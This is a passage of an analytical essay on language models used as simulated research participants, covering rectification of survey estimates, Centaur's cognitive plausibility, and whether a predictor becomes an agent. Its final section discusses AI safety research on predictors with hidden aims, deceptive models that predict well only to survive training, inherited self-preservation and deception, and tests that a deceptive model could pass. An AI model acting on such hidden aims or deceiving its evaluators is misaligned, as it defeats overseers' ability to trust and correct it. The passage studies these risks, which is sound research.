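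To use simulated answers as they are, researchers would have to show that the model's errors don't distort the quantity they want to measure. Hullman and colleagues point out that anyone who could show this would no longer need the simulation.

Rectification gets around this by measuring the errors on a small group of people. The model predicts answers for a large group of N people, for whom researchers know only background facts such as age and education. A smaller random sample of n people from the same population also answers the question. If ŷ is a predicted answer and y a real one, the corrected average is

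θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)

The first sum covers the large group and the second covers the people who answered. Suppose a model predicts that 62 percent of the large group would say yes. It also predicts 60 percent for the 200 people who answered, but only 51 percent of them said yes. The model's prediction for those 200 people is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large group is 62 − 9 = 53 percent.

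The 200 people alone would have given an estimate of 51 percent. The model adds 2 points because it predicts slightly more support in the large group than in the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too few people likely to say yes. This adjustment is the model's only contribution, and it is worth making only if the model can predict who is more likely to say yes.

If the model can't do this well, full correction makes the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone. A tuned version therefore multiplies every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1. In the example, the estimate becomes 51 + 2λ percent, so λ = 0 ignores the model and gives 51 percent, while λ = 1 gives the 53 percent above.

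How much the model helps depends on r, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers. With a very large N and the best λ, the estimate is as precise as one from n/(1 − r²) people without the model. If r is 0.3, the best λ in the example is also about 0.3, and the 200 answers give the same precision as about 220 would without the model. At λ = 1, they would give the precision of only about 146, because the model's errors add more noise than its predictions remove.

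In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested rectification on a national survey of diet and two opinion questions, with 100 human answers to each. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers missed the true average by 35 to 86 percent. With the tuned correction, the average error fell to between 3 and 5 percent.

Most of that improvement came from asking 100 people. The best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates consisted mainly of human answers, which are already unbiased in a random sample. The gain in precision is the fairer measure of the model's contribution. At best, 100 people's answers became as informative as 114 people's, and no method averaged a gain of more than 7 percent. Full correction, with λ = 1, reduced precision every time. Hullman and colleagues report a similar figure from a study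 of moral dilemmas, in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human ones as informative as 11,275 at most.

Human answers can also be used to fine-tune the model, but the same answers can't be used for both fine-tuning and correction. A model makes smaller errors on people it trained on than on everyone else, so a correction based on those people would be too small. Krsteski and colleagues tested five ways of dividing 1,000 answers from the diet survey between the two uses. Bias was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The gain in precision over using human answers alone was largest with 800 for fine-tuning, but that result was very uncertain and came with more bias. They recommend keeping 60 to 80 percent of the answers for correction, whereas the common practice is to use them all for fine-tuning.

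The formula for precision supports this advice. With 800 answers for correction, the estimate is at least as precise as one from 800 people, even if the model is useless. To match that precision with 200 answers, the fine-tuned model's predictions would need a correlation of 0.87 with people's answers. Current models predict individuals far too poorly to reach that. Krsteski and colleagues make an exception for researchers who want the best possible simulated respondents, for example to ask follow-up questions, and advise them to use all their data for fine-tuning.

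The exception arises because rectification corrects the estimate but doesn't change the simulated respondents. In the example, the researcher can report 53 percent, but 62 percent of the simulated respondents still say yes. If the researcher asks them a second question or looks at how their answers vary with income, the original errors remain, so each new quantity needs its own correction.

Applying one overall correction to every group can make the estimates for some groups worse. Suppose a model's estimate is 18 points too high for men and correct for women. If the groups are equal in size, the overall estimate is 9 points too high. Subtracting 9 from each group's estimate leaves the estimate for men 9 points too high and the estimate for women 9 points too low. In the diet survey, the overall correction reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised it for women from 4.6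 to 7.3 percent. It also reduced the error for the other five groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined.

Some methods correct individual answers. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask a language model to answer the same question several times as one person, then train a second, smaller model to predict that person's real answer from all the responses. This reduced individual errors by 24 and 27 percent on two surveys and by up to 71 percent on a school test. The method improves predictions of particular answers, but it doesn't change the language model, so the model won't answer the next question more realistically.

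Rectification would help even less with simulated players in an experiment such as a bandit task. It relies on the model predicting, before people respond, how their responses will differ. Centaur's simulated players usually start from the task instructions alone, so no simulated player corresponds to a particular human. If everyone faces the same task, the correlation between simulated and human scores is zero, the best λ is zero, and the corrected estimate is the human average.

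## Whether matching choices means matching the process behind them

A pollster who wants an average, or a psychologist comparing two designs for an experiment, only needs simulated participants to give the answers people would give, even if they don't think like people. But psychologists mainly study how people arrive at their choices, and Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Much of the dispute over the model is therefore about how it gets from the prompt to a choice.

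A model can output the same choices as people, compute them in a similar way, or explain them, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. If a table listed the exact probability that a person presses F next for every possible history in a bandit task, sampling from it would produce perfect synthetic participants. But looking up a number is nothing like deciding, and the table wouldn't explain why people press F. A model can also help explain behaviour without predicting it perfectly. The Rescorla–Wagner model misses much of what people do, but it offers a reason why a surprising payoff changes behaviour more than an expected one.

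Musslick and his co-authors, who found Centaur unreliable as a simulator, agree that a simulator needs only the right outputs. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids without modelling how the protein folds. Binz and colleagues don't claim to have explained human choices, and they leave it to future research to turn the model into a theory. The dispute is over whether Centaur computes its choices as people do.

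### From the same choices to the same process

An argument for that claim needs three premises:

1. Centaur's choices match people's.
2. They match in situations where different processes would lead to different choices.
3. No process unlike the human one would match in all of those situations.

Centaur's choices match people's fairly well in one-step prediction on familiar experiments, and less well over whole simulated sessions. But most trials reveal little about the process behind a choice. Someone playing a machine that keeps paying out will press it again whether they are tracking its value, planning ahead or following a habit. Bowers and colleagues object that nobody has severely tested Centaur, so it is unclear whether it reproduces many of the effects psychologists use to choose between theories. A low average NLL doesn't show whether it does. In tests so far, Centaur reproduced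 the two kinds of learner in the two-step task, but it missed the horizon effect, did badly at card sorting and recalled far more digits than a person could.

Rmus and colleagues searched more systematically for behaviour that reveals the process. The three tasks on which they tested Centaur came from a set of 30. They gave the full set to people and to the three AI assistants, with 50 runs for each assistant. On 13 of the tasks, the assistants' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers trained classifiers to tell people from machines on those 13 tasks and measured the chance that a classifier would rate a random human session as more human than a random machine session. Guessing gives 0.50. Classifiers that saw only the scores averaged 0.55, while those that saw how the player had done the task averaged 0.88.

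The features that distinguished people from AI assistants varied by task. In the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, both did equally well but clicked the squares in different patterns. In memory tasks, the features included how often players swapped two items and whether they recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In gambling tasks, they included how often players stayed with a deck after a win or left it after a loss. Some differences may have come from the interface, since the assistants worked from screenshots and responded with typed commands.

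These features are still behaviour, only measured in more detail, so a match doesn't establish that the model and people use the same process. A large difference does suggest that the processes differ.

Centaur came closer to people than the assistants did on features such as stickiness, the tendency to repeat a choice, and models trained with a penalty for departing from the human averages came closer still. If a model has just drawn from deck C and now gives C a probability of 0.30, its stickiness on that trial is 0.30, and this training pushes its average over the run towards the human average. The model can match that average without acquiring any human reason for repeating a choice.

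The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, closely matched people only on the features that the penalty covered. When trained on single choices alone, it differed from people on these features by an average Cohen's d of 0.62. Adding the penalty reduced this to 0.06, but the difference was 0.32 on features of the same tasks that the penalty left out. A model that had learned the human process should have matched people on those features too.

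### Different computations, identical choices

The premise that no other process would match fails even for the Rescorla–Wagner model. With a learning rate of 0.3, payoffs of 4 and then 2 points raise a machine's value from zero to 1.44, and the model can forget each payoff as soon as it has made the update. A second system could instead keep a list of all the payoffs and work out a weighted average before every choice:

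V = α Σ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the i-th of n payoffs. The calculation gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.44, and the two systems also agree after every other possible history. Their choice probabilities are identical, so no record of choices could show which system produced it. They would behave differently only if something interfered with their memories, for example by erasing some old payoffs. A person would struggle to remember a hundred payoffs, but Centaur has the whole list in its prompt on every trial.

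In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like performance. They tried to demonstrate the problem on the two-step task with five general-purpose models, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1. None had been fine-tuned on Psych-101. Instead, a retrieval program looked up notes on simulated games and added them to the prompt. The models' NLLs ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 on the magic-carpet version and better than unmodified Llama's 0.63.

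However, the notes included which options would pay out on the current trial, which no participant could know before choosing. When the team removed this information, the NLL rose to 0.67 for Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, about the same as guessing between two options. The test also covered only 300 decisions, and the team had to estimate each probability by asking the model 150 times, so it doesn't show that ordinary models predict people as well as Centaur does. It does illustrate the fallacy, because a system that was given the payouts in advance scored nearly as well as Centaur by a method no participant could have used.

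### Response times

If choices can't identify the process, evidence that Centaur was not trained to match might help. Centaur's uncertainty about each choice did predict people's response times better than Llama's or the cognitive models' did. Binz and colleagues measured this uncertainty by the entropy of a model's choice probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

Two options with probabilities of 0.50 each have an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.20, so people should respond faster in the second case.

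Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the result mostly reflects how well Centaur predicts choices. Entropy depends only on the choice probabilities, so any model with the same probabilities would predict response times equally well, however it worked. The two systems that compute V in different ways would get identical results. This objection seems right. The finding is good evidence that people hesitate when their choices are hard to predict, but it gives little reason to think that Centaur decides the way people do.

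In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur doesn't slow down on hard choices, since all of its responses take the same time apart from differences in hardware. They also question whether people and Centaur are doing the same task. In a go/no-go experiment, people must press a key as fast as they can when they see one colour and hold back when they see another, whereas Centaur reads a sentence that names the colour. Nobody has tested whether people behave the same way in the text version.

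### Brain activity

The brain data are stronger evidence, because Centaur's training included no brain recordings. In an earlier study, 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task while fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, recorded their brain activity. They saw either the magic-carpet story or an abstract version, and Psych-101 contains neither. Binz and colleagues extracted Centaur's internal state, the list of numbers that passes from one layer of the network to the next, before each choice and after each piece of feedback.

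For every participant and brain region, the team fitted a separate regression on two blocks of scanning to predict activity from these numbers, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's internal states predicted activity better than Llama's at every layer. The correlation peaked at about 0.37, which corresponds to roughly 14 percent of the variation in activity. A conventional cognitive model did substantially worse.

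A regression of this kind can use any information in the internal state that helps predict brain activity. Suppose a brain region responds whenever a participant finds treasure. A system that keeps a list of wins could predict that region's activity well, even if it used the list in a completely different way from the brain, or not at all. Orr and colleagues argue that the result shows only that both the brain and Centaur carry information about the task. The cognitive model's low score fits their reading, since it provides only a few numbers for the regression and Centaur provides thousands. Llama is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as Centaur. Its lower score suggests that fine-tuning made information related to brain activity easier to read from the network, but this is not evidence that Centaur and the brain share a procedure.

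The second brain analysis used scans of five people who had each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's when the team pooled the results across layers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013 (P = 0.045). No single layer showed a significant difference, and the layers are far from independent evidence because they belong to one network and were tested on the same five people. The team mainly wanted to check that fine-tuning on psychology experiments had not damaged the match in an unrelated setting, and the data support that conclusion much better than they support an improvement.

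Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high correlations with brain data are easy to get. They asked general-purpose models to give an activity level for each of 14 brain regions after every choice, and the results correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. But the prompt included an example of a typical activity profile, and they calculated each correlation across regions within a single decision. If some regions are always more active than others, copying the example every time would score well without predicting any change from one trial to the next. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that their figures aren't comparable with Centaur's 0.37, which measures how well its internal states predict changes within a region.

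### Scoring the mechanism

Da Pelo and colleagues also assess Centaur's design directly, using the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which gives a model three scores between 0 and 1 and combines them into a measure of cognitive plausibility. Half of the weight goes to the score for structure, which measures how many of the mechanisms in an accepted theory of the task are also in the model.

| Dimension | Weight | Basis for Centaur's score | Score |
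|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.50 | Has one of four required mechanisms | 0.17 |
| Generality | 0.25 | Handles numbers, reasoning and language, but not vision, other senses or movement | 0.37 |
| Performance match | 0.25 | Predicts choices well and makes human-like errors | 0.96 |
| Overall | | | 0.42 |

For the two-step task, the required mechanisms are learning a little from each outcome, planning with a model of where each first choice leads, holding information in memory between the choice and the reward, and limited memory. Centaur passes only on holding information in memory. Changing the weights by up to 30 percent keeps the overall score between 0.32 and 0.51, so the result doesn't depend on one exact set of weights.

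This conclusion depends on how the team judged the mechanisms. They judged that Centaur fails on learning because its weights stay fixed during the task. But the learning rate in a Rescorla–Wagner model stays fixed too, and only the value V changes. Centaur could hold something like V in its internal state, which changes with every line of the transcript. They also judged that it fails on planning because it has no explicit table of where each spaceship goes, but a network can represent such information without anyone building in a table. The missing memory limit is a more convincing failure, because Centaur's recall of long digit sequences is direct evidence of it.

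By the same arithmetic, psychologists' learning model for the two-step task would score about 0.67 even with zero for generality, assuming full marks for performance. It scores well mainly because it contains the equations that earn points on the grid. The grid therefore measures agreement with a current theory, so it is only as good a guide to human cognition as that theory.

A more direct test would be to search Centaur's internal states for a running value of each option, change that value, and see whether the choice changes as the theory predicts. Binz and colleagues propose examining the model's internal representations, partly to generate hypotheses about people, which new experiments could then test.

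### Whether the predictions explain anything

Even if Centaur computed choices as people do, a psychologist would still have to find out what the computation was. Bowers and colleagues write that "Successful prediction does not imply successful explanation" and say that explanatory theories are the main goal of their field. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". In their view, a theory of cognition has to identify the parts and operations that produce behaviour, and Centaur provides none in psychological terms.

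Orr and colleagues are especially concerned about what psychologists could learn if Centaur failed. When a Rescorla–Wagner model predicts badly, a psychologist can ask whether people learn at different rates from gains and losses, add a parameter and test it. If Centaur predicted no better than chance, the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's design or any of 70 billion weights, and none of these corresponds to a claim about people. A theory also rules out some results. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur's method could fit that pattern too.

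This criticism applies more to Centaur as a theory than to its use in building theories. In the product-ratings experiment, Centaur helped the researchers find the explanation, which was a formula that a psychologist can read. Orr and colleagues themselves credit the project with assembling a large and consistent dataset and adding to the methods for automating research.

### Reasoning written before a prediction

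Another approach is to have the model write an explanation along with its prediction. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in words before estimating what share of people would choose each of two gambles. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs without supplying a correct text to copy, and they did not tell the model which reasons to give. The model made 12 attempts at each problem, and the accuracy reward for each attempt depended on how close its estimate came to the human data. If 71 percent of people chose B and an attempt estimated 60 percent, the accuracy reward was 0.89.

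On 1,462 problems it hadn't trained on, the model had a mean squared error of 0.0148, a typical miss of about 12 percentage points. Two versions of the same model that gave estimates without written reasoning scored 0.0144 and 0.0155. The differences were not significant, so the model didn't need written reasoning to reach this level of accuracy.

The model that wrote its reasoning did use it to produce its predictions, though. Zhu and colleagues removed the final estimates from the reasoning and exchanged it between the trained model and the original Qwen. The original model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when it was given the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model's error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695 when it was given the original model's reasoning.

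It is much less clear that the model's text describes how people choose. The prompt asks the model to act as a "psychological theorist" and estimate what percentage of people will choose each option. A typical answer compares the average payoffs, mentions that many people avoid risk, and gives a percentage. The text shows the model forecasting other people's choices, which people don't normally do when choosing a gamble themselves.

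One of Zhu and colleagues' control experiments shows how far such reasoning can be from the process behind the choices. They replaced the human data with artificial data from a single rule, under which people favoured the gamble with fewer possible outcomes and ignored the payoffs and probabilities. The model learned to predict these choices with an average error approaching 3 percentage points. Its reasoning mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity still ranked only about sixth among the psychological factors it cited. Most of the others had played no part in generating the data. (The prompt still said that the choices came from people, which probably encouraged the model to list familiar biases.)

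The explanations can still be useful as hypotheses. Twenty volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, preferred the trained model's reasoning to the original model's in 61.5 percent of comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues doubt that this kind of training can produce a new theory, because it seems to bring out ideas already in the model. They suggest that a model trained only on text from before prospect theory would probably not have produced it.

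## Whether a predictor becomes an agent when its choices are acted out

Suppose a participant must choose between two machines, C and D, and a model like Centaur gives C a probability of 0.7. A researcher can report that number as a forecast and compare it with the participant's next choice. If a program instead samples C from the same probabilities and plays it, C is the choice made, and there is no participant's choice to compare it with.

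| | Reported as a forecast | Sampled and played |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Same | Same |
| Probability of C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Source of the choice | The participant | A random draw |
| Payoff that enters the record | Whatever the participant earned | Whatever the drawn choice earns |
| What could show that 0.7 is wrong | The choices of many people in this position | Nothing in the run itself |

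The run can't show that 0.7 is the wrong probability for C, because the program samples its choices from whatever probabilities the model gives. If the model gave C a probability of 0.2, the program would play C on 20 percent of such trials, and the model would be just as well calibrated about its own play.

Forecasts that influence what they forecast are a known problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the example of a price forecast that moves the market. In simplified notation, they require a released probability q for an event y to satisfy

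q = P(y | the system releases q)

A forecast that affects the outcome must still be accurate after that effect. In a market, there might be several such forecasts, or none. When the model's own draw decides the outcome, every probability from 0 to 1 is accurate, so only data from people can provide a reason to predict 0.7 rather than 0.2.

### The argument that the model has no aims

A simulated player that picks machines and collects points looks like an agent, but there is an argument that it has no aims of its own. Training rewarded the model only for predicting people's choices accurately. After any history, the best-scoring forecast is the true probability of each choice, so the model would lower its score by favouring an outcome. Drawing the player's choices from those probabilities adds no new objective. On this argument, anything the player seems to pursue must be something that people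 in its position pursue.

The premises come from AI safety research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of statements without having goals. The paper defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed. A classifier trained on log-likelihood is not, but it would be if its developers weighted one class twice as heavily as another. Centaur's training weighted presses of C and D equally, so Centaur is not goal-directed by this definition.

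In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a pure predictor as a model that would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. They assume that such a model makes the best prediction it can at each step, and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

Bengio and his co-authors developed the Scientist AI proposal into a formal argument in July 2026. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from making predictions in order to influence events. Their main requirement is that training never select a model based on the effects of releasing its predictions.

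### What the training rewards

Centaur's fine-tuning satisfies this requirement. People made all the choices in the training histories, so the model's outputs could not change any later line. Outputs that would steer a live session towards easy trials would therefore not have improved Centaur's training score by doing so.

This property would be easy to lose. Suppose developers had several versions of a model and kept the one that best predicted its own simulated sessions. A player that presses C 70 percent of the time has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.61 on its own choices, compared with 0.06 for one that presses C 99 percent of the time. The developers would end up with a monotonous player without intending to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the same concern about a system that maximises its long-term accuracy, since making the world more predictable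 would be a good way to improve that accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues say that their argument does not cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own actions, and some models of human choice have already been trained this way. Rmus and colleagues, for example, used a penalty that depended on sessions their models had played themselves. The aim was still to make the models resemble people, which seems fairly safe, although the smallest model mostly learned to satisfy the penalty.

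The penalty also made simulated card sorting more realistic, so researchers who want better synthetic participants have a good reason to use this kind of training, even though it weakens the case that the model has no aims.

### Where the best forecast is unique

Suppose people choose C with probability p after some history, and the model gives it probability q. The expected negative log-likelihood is

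L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This has a single minimum, at q = p. If p is 0.7, the expected score is 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.632 for 0.6 and 0.639 for 0.8.

Training, however, minimises the average of L over all the histories in the data, weighted by how often each occurs. The value of q at a history that never occurs has no effect on this average, and its value at a rare history has very little. Suppose one history in 10,000 is of a certain kind, and the model gives C a probability of 0.01 there when people choose it 70 percent of the time. The error adds 2.6 nats to L at those histories but only 0.00026 nats to the average. Oh and Gobet's eight models differed by up to 0.028 nats on familiar experiments, about a hundred times as much, and by up to 0.244 nats on new ones.

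*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies a similar gap in its own idealised design. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the condition has zero probability, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so a hidden process could determine which answer is given. The paper suggests refusing questions whose premise is contradictory or extremely improbable.

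The equivalent for a simulation would be to stop a run when the model gives the run's history too low a probability. This would rarely catch the model's own mistakes, because the history came from the model's own probabilities and will usually look ordinary by them, even if it would be odd for a person. A useful check would have to compare the run with human sessions or use a separately trained model of them.

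An unusual history also changes what a good forecast is. Once a participant has typed 100 digits from memory without a mistake, a sensible forecaster would suspect they had written the digits down and would expect the next one to be right too. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a good predictor infers an unusual cause from an unlikely observation. So when Centaur recalls 256 digits, its clearest failure is early in the list, where people begin to forget. By the end, near-perfect recall may be a reasonable prediction from the record so far.

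### Models that are close to the best forecast

No real model reaches the minimum of its training loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how many imperfect models are dangerous, meaning that releasing their predictions would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than an allowed amount, even with a filter on the output. They sort models into bands with nearly equal loss. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Then

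probability that training produces a dangerous model ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows from algebra, so the argument depends on the sizes of R and C, which no one can currently compute directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous models in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

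The team expects R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a model that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each, it would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 percent probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The calculation is only an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

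Centaur's behavior in the reversal task is a reason to doubt the intuition behind the example. A player that flipped a fair coin on every trial would choose the worse machine on all 50 trials after the reversal about once in a quadrillion runs. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* reports that Centaur did this in a set of only 32 runs. Its errors were far from independent, and repeating the last choice is enough to produce all 50. Such repetition is harmless in a gambling task, but it shows that a long series of errors in one direction need not be rare when one simple rule can produce it.

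### Whose aims appear in the output

People in a bandit task try to earn points, so a faithful simulation of them does too. If D starts to give more points than C, an accurate simulated participant will move to D, even though points are worth nothing to the model. Its choices favour one outcome over another, which meets the definition of a goal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

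But this goal depends on the transcript. Given the record of someone who presses C and D in strict alternation, an accurate model with the same weights would continue the alternation and ignore the payoffs. Hubinger and colleagues think it is basically right that predictors can be steered towards different goals in this way, an idea they call the prediction orthogonality thesis. *Toward an automated science of the mind* proposes to use this flexibility deliberately, for example to simulate how a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits would do a planning task. (On Psych-201, facts of this kind barely improved predictions, so Centaur may not be able to do it yet.)

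A model with no aims can therefore still produce behaviour that serves aims, including bad ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that people are agents who try to preserve themselves and sometimes deceive others, and that a system trained to imitate them may act on the same goals in situations its developers didn't foresee. A simulated participant has little opportunity to do this when choosing between two keys in a bandit task. It has more in an economic game, where a realistic simulated player should cheat or retaliate about as often as people do.

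To keep their predictor from inheriting human goals, Bengio and colleagues would not build it from an existing language model. They would also convert most of its training text into statements about who said what. Such a system would learn from "the participant pressed C" that a key press took place. Centaur was built from Llama and learned to produce the key press, so their safety argument doesn't cover it, even though its fine-tuning meets their main requirement.

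The aims in the output can also differ from those of the people in the data. When Centaur keeps playing a machine that loses four times out of five, it fails to reproduce an aim that nearly all participants had. An imprecise model could also blend different people's aims. Suppose half the participants try to earn points and the other half press whatever will end the session soonest. A model that makes poor use of the history might mix the two strategies on every trial, so the simulated player would pursue each aim only partly, unlike anyone in the data.

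### Aims added by the program around the model

Drawing each choice at temperature 1 adds no objective, but selecting among the outputs can add one. On the horizon task, Centaur's simulated players averaged 54.12 points, with a standard deviation of 2.89. If a program repeatedly ran ten players and kept only the highest scorer each time, the kept players would average about 58.6 points, assuming normally distributed scores. They would look much more strongly driven to score points than people, who averaged 52.78, although neither the weights nor the choice probabilities had changed. Bengio and colleagues want all such selection rules to be explicit and open to audit.

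Even without selection, feeding a model's outputs back into its prompt changes what kind of system it is. The Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that someone could turn it into an agent by putting its outputs and any new observations into the next question. Open-loop simulation feeds a model's outputs and new observations back to it in the same way.

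The 2026 paper also accepts that a system can be agentic when the predictor inside it is not, and its guarantee excludes agents built on top of the predictor. The two papers therefore give reasons to think that the predictor contributes no goals of its own, but they do not show that sampling is harmless, because they leave open what the whole loop will do.

In the 2025 paper, agency is a matter of degree and has three components: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). A simulated gambler has very few affordances, because it can only press keys in a program that returns made-up points. Connecting the same keys to a brokerage account would greatly increase its affordances without changing the model.

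Training on human behaviour also does not limit a model to what one person can do. The 2025 paper notes that such a model learns from many people, and that developers can give it tools and run many copies at once. Centaur, as a minor example, outperforms the people it imitates at remembering digits.

### What the experiments on Centaur can show

When Centaur ran on its own, researchers found excessive repetition, near-random play and superhuman memory. Habit can explain the repetition, weak use of the payoffs can explain the near-random play, and copying from the prompt can explain the memory, so none of these behaviors requires a hidden aim.

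However, nobody designed these experiments to detect hidden aims. If a model with a hidden aim would have been just as likely to produce the same results as a model without one, the results are not evidence for either possibility. Anyone who thinks Centaur has no hidden aims has to rely on how it was trained rather than on these experiments.

Accurate forecasts don't settle whether a model is an agent either. Hubinger and colleagues list nine things that a language model might be internally, ranging from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent that predicts well only because this helps it get through training. They discard four, including the rules of thumb, because they don't expect them to scale to human-level ability. Of the remaining five, two simply predict and three are agents of some kind, and any of them could score well on the training task. Centaur's failures look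 so much like the work of crude rules that the rules of thumb may still describe it best.

There are theoretical but inconclusive reasons to expect no hidden aim. Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is a very simple goal for a model that already understands the world, so training is less likely to produce a model that has some other goal and only appears to be a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a related argument about the design it proposes, which favours short explanations. Ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make an explanation 1,024 times less likely before any data came in. But Hubinger and colleagues also note that a predictor needs a rule for what to predict in situations unlike its training data, and they worry that "do whatever gains the most power" might be a shorter rule than one for honest prediction.

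They also propose behavioural tests for signs of agency, such as asking a model whether it wants money or how it would respond to being shut down. Human answers provide the baseline. A model that seeks resources much more than people do is probably not just predicting people. These tests can't prove that a model is safe, because a deceptive one could give the expected answers.

One of their tests could be adapted for Centaur. In the original test, the researcher tells the model that people will try to carry out whatever it predicts, and checks whether it starts to favour outcomes that are simple to predict. The researcher then repeats the test, saying that people will ignore the prediction. For Centaur, a bandit task could have two machines with equal payoffs, where pressing one leads to later trials on which nearly everyone makes the same choice, and pressing the other leads to trials on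 which people disagree. A model that was trying to make its own future easier to predict would favour the first machine. People might also prefer easy trials, so the experiment would need human data from the same task. Centaur's training gives no reason to expect a stronger preference than people show, so a clear excess would be especially informative.

### A record of behaviour or an agent

A simulated session can be understood as an example of what a participant might do, sampled from the model's predicted probabilities. A psychologist can learn from it much as a forecaster learns from a storm generated by a weather model. On this view, any goals visible in the session belong to the kind of person it depicts. This fits how Centaur was trained, and it is a sensible way to treat a session that a researcher will only read and analyse.

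Calling the model a predictor is less helpful once its choices have effects. A program that trades shares like an impulsive investor can lose its owner's money, even if the model is only predicting what such an investor would do. Anyone deciding what to connect the program to needs to know how it responds to gains and losses, what it can buy and who can stop it. For these purposes the program is an agent, whether or not it has aims of its own.

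Research with synthetic participants can fall between prediction and agency. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Centaur made roughly 120,000 choices, each a single token drawn at temperature 1. The trials were independent and gave no feedback, so a simulated participant had nothing to pursue from one trial to the next, and its choices can naturally be read as a record. But they also steered the search for theories, so a systematic error in Centaur could have misdirected the whole search even if Centaur had no aim.

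*Toward an automated science of the mind* recommends calibrating simulators against held-out human data. This restores the independent check that is lost when a program acts out the model's choice, but only in situations where someone has recorded what people do.
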